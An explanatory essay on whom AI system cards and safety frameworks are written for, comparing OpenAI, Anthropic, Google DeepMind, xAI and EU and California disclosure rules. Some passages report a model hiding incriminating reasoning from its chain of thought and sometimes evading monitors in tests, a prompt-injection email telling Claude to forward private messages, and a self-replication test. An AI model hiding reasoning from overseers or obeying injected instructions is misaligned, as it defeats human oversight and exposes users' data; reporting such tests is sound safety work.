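# Who frontier AI system cards are written for, and how the audience shapes what they report

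## What are system cards and safety frameworks, and who were they first meant for?

System cards and safety frameworks are documents in which AI companies describe the risks of their frontier models and the steps they take against those risks. Frontier models are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Companies post these documents publicly online, so regulators, business customers, researchers, journalists and the public can read the same text, though they want different things from it.

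A model card is a document that accompanies a model and describes its uses, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) contains one of the first, a single page on a program that detects smiles in photographs. A system card is longer and also covers safety testing, safeguards and the decision to release. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) runs to about 60 pages and covers usage policies and abuse monitoring as well as the language model itself. Companies use the two names loosely, and "card" alone can mean either.

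A safety framework is a company's standing policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a set level of danger. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company could release only models that scored "medium" or lower on a four-step risk scale with safeguards in place. A risk report is a company's reasoned assessment of how much danger its models pose at a given time, separate from any one model's system card. The OpenAI policy included an internal forerunner of such reports. Its Preparedness team, which studies severe risks, was to send a company advisory group regular reports with the latest evidence and recommended changes.

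### The model card and its seven readers

Mitchell and her co-authors, most of them at Google, posted their proposal in October 2018 and presented it at a conference in January 2019. They were responding to failures that came to light only after companies had put models into use. One of their examples was Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student whose face commercial recognition systems failed to detect. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers had no way to see such problems in advance, so Mitchell and her co-authors asked developers to attach a record of one or two pages to each released model. The record would state the model's intended and unsuitable uses and break test results down by group (age, sex, skin type) and by combinations of groups.

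Their card for the smile detector shows how this was supposed to work. The detector's false discovery rate (the share of its "smiling" labels that were wrong) was much higher for older men than for other groups. It also had a higher false negative rate for men as a whole, which means it missed a larger share of their real smiles. A reader could conclude that the detector was adequate for an app that picks out cheerful snapshots but a poor choice for a varied population.

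The proposal names seven groups of readers and what each stood to gain.

| Reader | What the card was to offer |
|---|---|
| Machine learning practitioners | A sense of how well the model suits its intended uses, and a way to track it over time |
| Model developers | Comparison with other models, and help in deciding how to train their own |
| Software developers who build on the model | Information for design and implementation |
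| Policymakers | An understanding of how a system may fail or succeed in ways that affect people |
| Organisations | Grounds for deciding whether to adopt the technology |
| Individuals with some machine learning knowledge | Options for fine-tuning, combining models or adding rules |
| People whom the model affects | A better grasp of how it works, and information for pursuing remedies |

Five of the seven groups build, adapt or buy models. Mitchell and colleagues also expected companies to publish cards partly for commercial reasons, since cards help potential users choose a model. They intended the card to accompany a model after a careful review had already found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks, so the card was not designed to argue for release.

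The list describes hopes, and Mitchell and colleagues left it to later research to find out how different readers interpret and use cards. They allowed companies to withhold proprietary training methods. They also conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, so they wanted outside audits as well. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, later found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, so people who pick models do seem to respond to them. Download counts provide no evidence about the people a model is later used on.

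### From model cards to system cards

A card for one model works best when that model does the whole job, but a social media feed runs on many models. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a prototype card for the system that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. Meta reasoned that an image classifier may flag harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another, so documenting the classifier alone leaves out what happens to the user. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, describes the design, which has an opening page with a diagram of the whole system, links from there to the model cards of its parts, and a walkthrough with an example input.

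Meta hoped that both experts and nonexperts would understand the result, and it still writes in an accessible tone. Its *Instagram Feed AI system* card, updated in June 2026, addresses the user directly and begins with "the content you see on your Instagram Feed".

OpenAI adopted the name "system card" but wrote for a different reader. A footnote in the GPT-4 card credits Mitchell's model cards, Meta's system cards and OpenAI's own April 2022 document on the risks of DALL·E 2, an image generator. Accounts of the origin differ. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card, while *AI Documentation Frameworks Compared*, from AI Usage Cards, attributes an academic version to two other authors in the same year. OpenAI said it focused on safety problems to motivate further work on measuring and reducing them. More than 50 outside experts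 probed the model. The company compared an early version with few safeguards to the version it released, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet do so.

In the closing pages, OpenAI urges other developers to adopt layers of safeguards and test for emergent risks, and calls for more research from other labs and academia. A business considering GPT-4 would learn something from the card, but less than from a card of the 2018 kind. For example, OpenAI warned that it had cherry-picked the sample outputs to illustrate hazards, so they don't show how often a customer would encounter one. In under five years, the main intended reader had changed from the person choosing a model to the AI safety specialist.

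### The first safety frameworks

Safety frameworks had governments and rival companies among their readers from the beginning. Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials, and requires stricter precautions at each higher level. Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever its precautions fell behind. It called the policy a "public commitment" and said it mainly concerned internal testing and development, so the company's own staff have to follow it. It also committed to publish a model card for each significant new model.

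In the announcement, Anthropic (2023) hoped that policymakers, nonprofits and other companies would find the policy useful. It also assured customers that their current use of Claude, its language model, would not change. Anthropic has since described itself as the first major AI company to publish such a policy and credited the original idea to the Alignment Research Center.

The British government was then preparing an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and had asked for policies of this kind. Anthropic welcomed the request in *Responsible Capability Scaling* and wanted all frontier developers to adopt such a policy. OpenAI also prepared an update for the summit. It described a framework still in development, according to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The finished beta followed on 18 December 2023 and graded four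 kinds of risk from low to critical: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI encouraged others in the industry to do something similar.

Anthropic and OpenAI both continued to present their frameworks to outsiders. In the October 2024 revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic wrote that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". The word "exportable" suggests that the company wanted others to copy the policy. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed its framework as progress on promises it had made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

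### Why one document struggles to serve several readers

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) start from the decisions that readers have to make. Both had worked on such questions for decades in corporate sustainability reporting. Investors allocate capital, so they need to know how AI affects a company's finances. Governments make policy and enforce rules, so they need information about effects on society and the economy. Civil society organisations look for harm to people that they can campaign against, and researchers want information that helps them plan safety and security work.

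Materiality, a principle of financial reporting, links a report's contents to its readers' decisions. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's primary users. Whether a fact is material therefore depends on who those users are. Allison-Hope and Wallace give the example of benchmark scores, which researchers and customers can use but investors and policymakers mostly can't. They add that some readers care about the model, some about the system around it and some about the corporation, and they doubt that a single report can satisfy everyone.

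Different readers need different information about the same result. For example, OpenAI reported in the GPT-4 system card that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding invented facts in answers to open questions. A company can use that figure to choose between the two models. A researcher who wants to check it needs the test questions and the grading method. An official considering a rule for chatbots would rather know how often wrong answers hurt people, which an internal test score doesn't measure.

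Some conflicts between readers' needs are easy to fix. Mitchell and colleagues noted that the operators of a surveillance system want few missed detections, while the people under surveillance want few false alarms. They recommended reporting all the error rates and explaining which ones the developer had prioritized. Putting a short overview at the front of a longer document also helps readers with different levels of expertise. But neither remedy works when information that helps one reader could help another do harm. Procope and colleagues worried that attackers could use a system card to reverse-engineer the system, and they envisaged giving different groups access to different levels of information, which amounts to writing several documents.

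Allison-Hope and Wallace argue from experience in another field and offer no study of people who read AI documents. They also have a stake in the matter, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose draft disclosure recommendations the article promotes, and Allison-Hope has it as a client. They probably dismiss the value of test results to policymakers too quickly. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, evaluation results determine whether the company may release a model, so an official who wants to know whether that policy works has to look at them. The definition of materiality still holds despite these objections, but applying it to a system card requires first knowing who the primary users are.

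### What "audience" can mean

The word "audience" covers three often different groups: the readers a document names, the people who actually read it, and the readers whose reactions the author has in mind while writing.

Mitchell and colleagues named the people a model affects as intended readers. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, a guide to documenting machine learning, warns that these people, such as someone whose credit score comes from a model, are less likely to know that the documentation could exist. A company can therefore name them as readers in good faith without reaching them.

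A company may write with a reader in mind whom it doesn't name. No company lists attackers as an audience, but Meta was considering them when it wrote that too much detail in a card could help them. Anthropic's 2023 announcement is a milder case. Anthropic hoped to inspire policymakers, nonprofits and other companies, but it also promised that its products would stay available. That promise means little to any of those groups, but it makes sense as a message to customers who might worry.

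Only this last kind of reader can influence a text before it comes out, so it matters most to the question of whether audience shapes safety reporting. It is also the hardest to identify, because companies seldom publish their drafts or explain their cuts.

### How to infer the audience

Four kinds of evidence help show whom a document is written for. The most direct is the company's own statement of its intended readers. It is also the easiest to produce. Meta could easily say it hoped both experts and nonexperts would understand its cards, and a company can list many intended readers without changing a line for any of them.

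A legally required recipient is firmer evidence of who a document is written for. Laws and official codes that require a document, as California's and the EU's now do for some frontier models, usually specify who must receive it and what it must contain. These requirements explain the required parts of a document, but not why a company adds a hundred more pages.

A card's content and technical level can confirm or contradict what a company says about its intended audience. Readers need no training to follow the Instagram card, but the GPT-4 card requires some familiarity with fine-tuning and classifiers, whoever it was meant for. Style can mislead, though, because specialists tend to write like specialists even when they are trying to reach other readers.

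OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework provided for detailed internal reports on safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews these reports and advises the company's leadership on whether a model is safe enough to deploy, while the public gets findings with each frontier release. The fuller text therefore goes to the people involved in the deployment decision. The public version may be shorter because the company cares less about outside readers, or because it cut text for security or to protect trade secrets. Outside readers can't tell which without knowing what it cut.

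## What do the companies publish, and whom do they say it is for?

The largest AI companies usually release safety information about a new model in a long technical document and a shorter version. They describe the contents in some detail but seldom say whom they expect to read them. Where a company publishes a document, how it writes the short version and which topics it covers at length are therefore better evidence of the intended readers than its statements of purpose.

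### OpenAI's cards, addenda and overview

OpenAI keeps its cards on a dedicated website, *Deployment safety*, whose one-sentence statement of purpose says the company is "sharing the technical work we do to make our systems safe", including test results, the risks it measures and the steps it takes to improve. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* describes itself as "a detailed report of the work we did" to understand and reduce the model's risks before deployment. Both statements describe the work of OpenAI's staff, and neither mentions an intended reader or a decision that the card should help someone make.

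In autumn 2026 the site listed cards for a cybersecurity model, an image generator and a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material, along with several addenda for new models closely related to one that already has a card. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra and discusses the same topics as the Astra card in much the same order. Other updates rely more on earlier documents. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, states that the company's approach to safety is largely the one described in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards. This suits someone who reads every card as it comes out, but a bank considering GPT-5.2 for its call centre would have to open three documents.

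OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does provide a short version, opening with the seven points that the company considers most important to know about the launch. Five of them report improvements or new protections. The first point is that Astra reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under OpenAI's safety framework, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The fifth, which is unwelcome news about oversight, is that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) and less likely to put incriminating information there. In tests where OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

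OpenAI also posts these points on its main website, where far more people are likely to see them. Its *Safety Overview* repeats the card's wording on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and monitoring. OpenAI has thus extracted a short version without rewriting it for a different reader. The card's overview uses the phrase "Pareto improvement" (a gain on one measure with no loss on another) without explaining it.

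A third kind of page tracks results over time. According to *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, an article on the consumer technology site Tom's Guide, OpenAI launched a Safety Evaluations Hub to share figures "on an ongoing basis", since system cards only describe safety at launch. The article presented the hub as a response to claims that OpenAI wasn't taking safety seriously. If so, the company was writing partly with its critics in mind, though the hub's stated purpose is to provide access to results.

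### Anthropic's full card and plain summary

Anthropic named its readers more openly when it launched its Transparency Hub in February 2025. It wrote that the site would give "users, policymakers, and stakeholders" a clear view of how it develops and deploys models (Anthropic, 2025), though "stakeholders" could mean almost anyone. Anthropic also gave a more specific reason for the site. It wanted a single framework for answering the growing number of documentation requirements in transparency initiatives and voluntary commitments, so the bodies behind those requirements were readers too. The first figures it published there covered banned accounts, appeals, reports to a US child protection organisation and government requests for data, which concern the running of an online service more than the safety of any one model.

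By October 2026 the hub had a summary of each recent model with a link to its full system card. Anthropic rewrote the assessments for these summaries, although it says on the hub that it distilled "comprehensive technical assessments into accessible highlights" (Anthropic, 2026). One example is its treatment of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. In the summary for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model, Anthropic explains the attack with an email whose hidden text tells Claude to forward the user's private messages. It then reports that an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 83.2% for the previous Haiku model to 7.1%.

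In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that its "defender success rate averaged per defender query" against the same kind of attack rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. A specialist will notice that this figure is an average over individual queries, while Anthropic's is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works, which will always look worse for the same model. Someone who compared Anthropic's 7.1% with OpenAI's 0.21% failure rate would badly overestimate the gap between the products, and the attacks also differed.

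Anthropic's choice of highlights also suggests that it is writing for a general reader, since a software engineer would probably have picked different ones. The summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5 covers political even-handedness, which Anthropic tests with 1,350 pairs of requests for the same thing from opposite political sides. The summary for Haiku 5.5, which was released in the month before the US midterm elections, covers questions about voting. The one for Opus 5.5 describes how the model handles conversations about disordered eating.

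These summaries include some results unfavourable to Anthropic. Compared with its predecessor, Sonnet 5.5 gave slightly more wrong answers to factual questions and, when developers access it directly, acknowledges opposing views a little less often. Anthropic also repeats that in August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk from its models' misbehaviour from "very low" to "low". But the hub is of limited use to a buyer. Under "Benchmarked Capabilities" it only refers readers to Section 8 of the full card, and under "Acceptable Uses" it only links to Anthropic's usage policy.

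Other documents serve customers better than system cards do. Anthropic lists its system cards in its developer documentation, where programmers go for help with building on Claude, but it also publishes a launch page for each major model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has sections on safety and alignment, performance, data privacy and availability. It gives the price as $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) and $40 per million output tokens. It also explains that Fable and Mythos are one underlying model, and that Fable has extra safeguards so that anyone can use it, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A company could decide which version it needs from this page alone.

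### Google DeepMind's short card and long report

Google DeepMind separates its documents by depth and by type of risk. Its *Model cards* hub has more than 50 entries, covering robotics models and models that generate text, images, video and music. The company describes the cards as "simple, structured overviews of how an advanced AI model was designed and evaluated". Such an overview is closer to the one- or two-page record that Mitchell and her co-authors proposed in 2018 than anything OpenAI or Anthropic now calls a card.

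Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says that model cards provide "essential information" about limitations, safeguards and safety performance. It describes technical reports as "similar to academic papers" and recommends them to readers who want more detail. It doesn't say who needs only the essentials, but the comparison with academic papers makes it fairly clear that the longer reports are for researchers.

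Google DeepMind covers severe risks in a separate report. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) begins with the history of the company's safety framework and the dangers the framework covers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research and harmful manipulation. The framework also takes an exploratory approach to models that pursue the wrong aims. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published eleven months later, runs to more than 90 pages and has an executive summary. Its new title resembles the name of the safety and security report that signatories of the EU Code of Practice send to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor of general-purpose AI. Google may have had the regulator in mind, or the industry may only be adopting a common vocabulary.

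Splitting the material this way keeps the card short, but readers who want the full evidence on severe risks need a second document. OpenAI and Anthropic put that evidence in the system card itself, which makes their cards much longer.

### Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Meta writes different documents for different readers. Its Instagram card is for users who wonder why a post appeared in their feed. For its frontier models, it publishes a safety and preparedness report. The title suggests an account of severe risks, which an Instagram user is unlikely to look for.

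xAI, the developer of Grok, began publishing cards later than its main American rivals. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), from August of that year, the company says that it describes its "current evaluation methodology, results, and mitigations". xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) followed a month later and sorts the tests into three groups: potential for abuse, worrying tendencies in the model's behaviour, and capabilities that could serve both good and harmful ends.

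The text suggests that xAI had several kinds of reader in mind. xAI says that it tested versions "now available to our customers, including in the EU", and adds a section of further transparency commitments. Test scores don't depend on where the model is sold, so the mention of the EU was probably for officials or for customers who must answer to them. According to the later card, xAI automatically adds a fixed text reminding Grok of its safety policy when businesses building on the model send it a request, which matters to those businesses. Researchers would want to know that xAI ran the tests on a near-final version of the model.

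DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes open-weight models, meaning anyone can download a model's internal parameters and run it on their own machines. Google does the same with its Gemma family, which accounts for 15 of the entries on Google's hub. OpenAI can filter requests to Astra and watch for abuse, so customers get those protections even if they ignore the card. Someone running a downloaded model has to supply those protections themselves, so the documentation has to give them instructions that a ChatGPT user doesn't need.

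Free Systems' *Model Cards* is an online index that turns the documentation of 28 models, including some from DeepSeek, Meta and xAI, into trading cards. Free Systems uses the same format for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra, but the companies' own documents vary widely in length and subject.

### How long the documents are

For *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards, about 476,000 words in all, and also drew on launch pages and test reports. They put the average system card at about 30,700 words. At 250 words a minute, that takes about two hours to read, and the whole collection takes about 32 hours.

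Twenty-two cards averaging 30,700 words would come to about 675,000 words, well over the stated total. The most likely explanation is that the average covers only the longer documents that companies call system cards and leaves out short model cards like Google's. The average is also a poor guide to any one company. Free Systems puts the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words, and Campsie and colleagues say it is OpenAI's longest in the collection, so every OpenAI card is below the average. Anthropic's cards, which are the longest, raise it. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gives the length of Anthropic's June 2026 card as 319 pages.

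Campsie and colleagues also write that Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, was the first Grok model with an extensive model card. The claim depends on the word "extensive", because xAI had published cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast a year earlier.

A card's length alone is a poor guide to its intended reader. Campsie and colleagues found that some companies fill their cards with capability benchmarks (standard tests of skills such as coding or mathematics), while others give more space to safety tests, the model's behaviour or the decision to release it.

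### What fills the pages

The table shows roughly how much space OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra and Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon give each subject, based on the page numbers in their tables of contents. The OpenAI percentages are shares of the 67 pages before the chapter on severe risks. The Google percentages are shares of the 87 pages between the introduction and the detailed alignment tests, which start on page 92. Both documents continue beyond those points, so the percentages show emphasis rather than exact proportions of the whole. The Anthropic column lists the chapters that cover each subject in the company's autumn 2026 cards.

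| Content | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card | Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Argon report | Anthropic, autumn 2026 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability scores | No chapter in this part | No chapter in this part | Chapter 8 |
| Misuse | 4 pages (6%) on resistance to attacks; severe risks follow from page 71 | 42 pages (48%) | Mainly chapters 2 and 3, with parts of 4 and 5 |
| Model behaviour and loss of control | 51 pages (76%) | 29 pages (33%) | Chapter 6 and part of chapter 2 |
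| Everyday harms, including health advice and false answers | 9 pages (13%) | No chapter in this part | Chapter 4, with false answers in chapter 6 |
| Instructions for use | No chapter in this part | No chapter in this part | Separate usage policy |

The Astra card seems to be written mainly for alignment researchers. OpenAI spends about 23 pages on alignment and 28 on whether people can detect misbehaviour by monitoring the model, including 12 on the model's ability to evade monitors. Safety for users under 18, which a parent might look for, takes up two pages, and false answers take up one. This emphasis fits OpenAI's description of the card as technical work better than it fits the decision to put an extract on the company's main website.

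OpenAI's test scores also take expertise to interpret. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that it built its main safety benchmark from cases that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It ran those tests without the additional safeguards that protect the finished product, and it advises against comparing the results directly with scores in earlier cards. These are sound practices for finding a model's weaknesses, but they mean that a customer can't tell from the scores how often the product will fail.

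OpenAI's next major card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, puts the assessment of severe risks straight after the short opening chapters. In the Astra card, that assessment began on page 71. The new order suits someone checking the release against OpenAI's safety framework, such as a regulator or an outside evaluator. But the two cards appeared less than eleven weeks apart, so OpenAI's idea of its reader may not have changed as much as the new layout suggests.

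Google's report is more clearly designed for that kind of checking. For each of the three misuse dangers (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation), Google DeepMind sets out the threat, assesses whether the model has reached a critical level of capability, describes independent testing and draws a conclusion. An official or auditor can find the same step in each chapter. A business that wants to know how often Gemini gets facts wrong has little reason to open the report. Google says its model cards contain the essentials, which suggests that it expects such readers to start with those.

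Anthropic publishes the widest mix of material. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the company's November card in order: training, severe risks, cybersecurity, safeguards and harmlessness, then the safety of models that act on a user's behalf. The card also assesses the model's own welfare, which matters to some researchers and philosophers but to hardly any buyers. The company's other autumn cards put capability scores in chapter 8, although customers and journalists might well turn to those first. No single reader would need all of this. The opening lines, however, are written for a broader public. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 begins with progress in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving, then explains how the two versions differ in their safeguards.

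These documents now contain almost no instructions for use. Mitchell and her co-authors wanted the card itself to list a model's intended and unsuitable uses. Anthropic now refers readers to a separate policy, and neither OpenAI nor Google has a chapter on them in the parts measured above. People who build products still need this information, but the companies no longer treat the safety document as the place for it.

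Page counts are imperfect evidence of who a system card is written for, because a chapter can be long for reasons unrelated to its readers. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and the company had recently tightened its controls after a security incident during testing, so it had more than usual to explain about the model's behaviour. Charts and additional test results also make a chapter longer.

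The people known to study the cards closely are specialists, whatever the companies intend. The Centre for AI Security and Safety, part of the Norwegian research organisation Simula, compared Anthropic's June card with four of its predecessors and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable they are. The centre's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes system cards as technical reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most major cards at length in his newsletter, skips much of their content. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), he writes that many things have to be in a card "in case something goes wrong", even though they look exactly as one would expect. If he is right, OpenAI wrote some of those pages for investigators, lawyers or journalists who will open the card only after an accident.

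## What does the law require them to tell regulators, customers and the public?

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both entitle officials to information that the public doesn't receive. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice send the regulator a full safety report on each of their most capable models, but are allowed to publish only a summary. SB 53 requires companies to publish most of the information it covers and to give the state confidential reports on serious incidents and the risks of using models inside the company. The EU also entitles business customers to information, which California doesn't.

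### The EU form and its three readers

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies can follow the voluntary Code of Practice or show in other ways that they comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Following the Code isn't conclusive proof that a company has met its legal duties, but the Code lists what each audience should receive.

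Companies can use the *Model Documentation Form* to record the facts they must document about a general-purpose model. Each row has tick boxes for three readers but none for the public. The three readers are the AI Office, the national authorities that supervise AI in EU member states, and downstream providers, which are businesses that build their own products on another company's model.

The rows on size and training show how to read the columns. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Its training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Suppose a company used 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model with 73 billion parameters on 54 trillion tokens of text over 70 days. Regulators, customers and the public would be entitled to different versions of those facts.

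| Fact about the model | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 73 billion | 50 billion to 100 billion | 50 billion to 100 billion |
| Training compute | 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations | About 10²⁵ operations | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | 54 trillion tokens | 50 trillion tokens | Nothing |
| Training time | 70 days, plus the total running time of the chips | 1 to 3 months | Nothing |

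The AI Office is the best-informed reader, but companies need to give it only two significant figures for parameters and compute. National authorities get an order of magnitude for compute, so they can't tell whether a company used 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a few times as many. Customers get a size range, and the top one is "more than 1 trillion parameters", so they would get the same answer for a model of 2 trillion parameters as for one of 20 trillion.

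The form gives no reason for the coarser figures. The most likely reason is trade secrecy, since size, compute and data together would help a rival work out how a company trained its model. But the form isn't entirely consistent in protecting trade secrets. National authorities can get the energy used in training to two significant figures, and an engineer who knew which chips the company used could probably use that to narrow down the compute.

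Most of the other rows match what each reader has to do. Only downstream providers receive the technical means of integrating the model and details of the hardware and software it requires. Only officials can learn how the company obtained its data, why it made its main design choices, and how it looked for illegal material and bias in the data. All three readers can get the intended or prohibited uses, the acceptable use policy and the kinds of product the model suits. The entries are short, with a recommended 200 words on uses and 400 on the training process. No row covers the results of safety tests. A bank could learn from its part of the form how to connect the model to its call-centre software, but not how often the model gives callers wrong answers.

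Downstream providers, including small software firms, should receive their items without having to ask. The AI Office must make a request that states its legal basis and purpose, and it can ask only for items strictly necessary for its work at the time. National authorities must go through the AI Office. The AI Office may therefore never see the most precise figures for a particular model, even though it has a right to request them.

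The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) also gives downstream providers the right to request any additional information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to meet their own obligations under the Act. The company must answer within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional, but it can still protect its trade secrets. For many businesses this right probably matters more than the form, which has no section for a model's failures.

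Under the chapter, signatories are only "encouraged to consider" whether they can disclose some or all of the documentation to the public. A separate provision of the Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content used for training. Companies that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to produce the documentation unless the model falls into the Act's highest risk class.

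### The Model Report and its public summary

That class consists of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could affect health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. For these models, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out a much more demanding document called the Model Report. The company prepares it before putting the model on the market and sends it to the AI Office without being asked.

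In the report, the company has to justify in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable and state what would make that justification fail. The company also has to explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The Office gets the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message), a description of the security measures, and an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

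The company must also include every evaluation result that helps explain the risks, and describe how it ran and scored the tests. It must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. These samples let an official read what the model wrote and judge whether the company scored it fairly, which a table of results doesn't allow.

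The Code of Practice by Samwald and colleagues lets companies withhold little from the Office. A company can redact its Model Report only where national security law requires it. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, although the Office may accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They must also give the Office unredacted access to their safety frameworks within five business days of approving them.

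Measure 10.1 of the same chapter covers records that the company keeps and hands over on request. These include detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, the evaluations and their results, and the safety measures. The company keeps them for at least ten years after the model's release, so the AI Office could use them to investigate a problem discovered years later.

Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories publish summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safety or security measures if published. The summary of a Model Report must still include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and of the precautions taken. Signatories don't have to publish a Model Report summary for a model that meets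 the Code's criteria for being at least as safe as one already assessed.

Suppose a company tests whether its model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. The AI Office gets the scores, the method and samples of the answers. The public may learn only that the model stayed below the company's danger threshold, so a researcher who doubts the grading can't check it. Withholding the sample answers is easy to defend because they might contain usable instructions. The case for withholding commercial information is weaker because doing so protects the company, not the public.

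The condition for publishing is also loose. Measure 10.2 doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the first decision falls to the company. The company also doesn't have to mark where it removed something, so a reader of the summary can't tell a short assessment from a long one with most of its contents cut.

Some companies publish far more than this minimum. A few pages of high-level description would have satisfied Measure 10.2, but Google DeepMind published a long report on Gemini 4 Argon. The Code helps explain why that report exists and why it follows the same steps for each misuse danger.

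### What SB 53 makes companies publish

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers a narrower range of risks and relies much more on publication. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. System card sections on political even-handedness, eating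 disorders or ordinary factual errors fall outside this definition, so companies must have other reasons for including them.

Large developers have to write a safety framework, publish it on their websites and follow it. The framework describes how the company approaches ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. If the company makes a material change, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for legal duties of this kind.

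The law also requires a transparency report whenever a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every frontier developer has to include seven items:

- its website
- a way for people to contact it
- the release date
- the languages that the model supports
- the kinds of output that it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on use

A customer would look for most of these on a product page. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their frameworks. These additions are more useful to officials and researchers than to customers.

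The statute lets a company publish all of this in a larger document and names system cards and model cards as examples, so a system card can also serve as a legal filing. SB 53 may explain why a company reports on its framework and its outside evaluators, but it can't explain the length of the cards, because the seven facts and four summaries would fit in a few pages. The law also requires one part of the 2018 model card proposal, the statement of intended uses. A company whose card omits the intended uses has to publish them in a separate report.

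California requires more openness about redaction than Measure 10.2 does. Companies may redact these public documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, so readers should at least learn that something is missing. Companies must also keep the full text for five years, but the statute doesn't require them to send it to the state, so California's officials may start with the same redacted version as everyone else.

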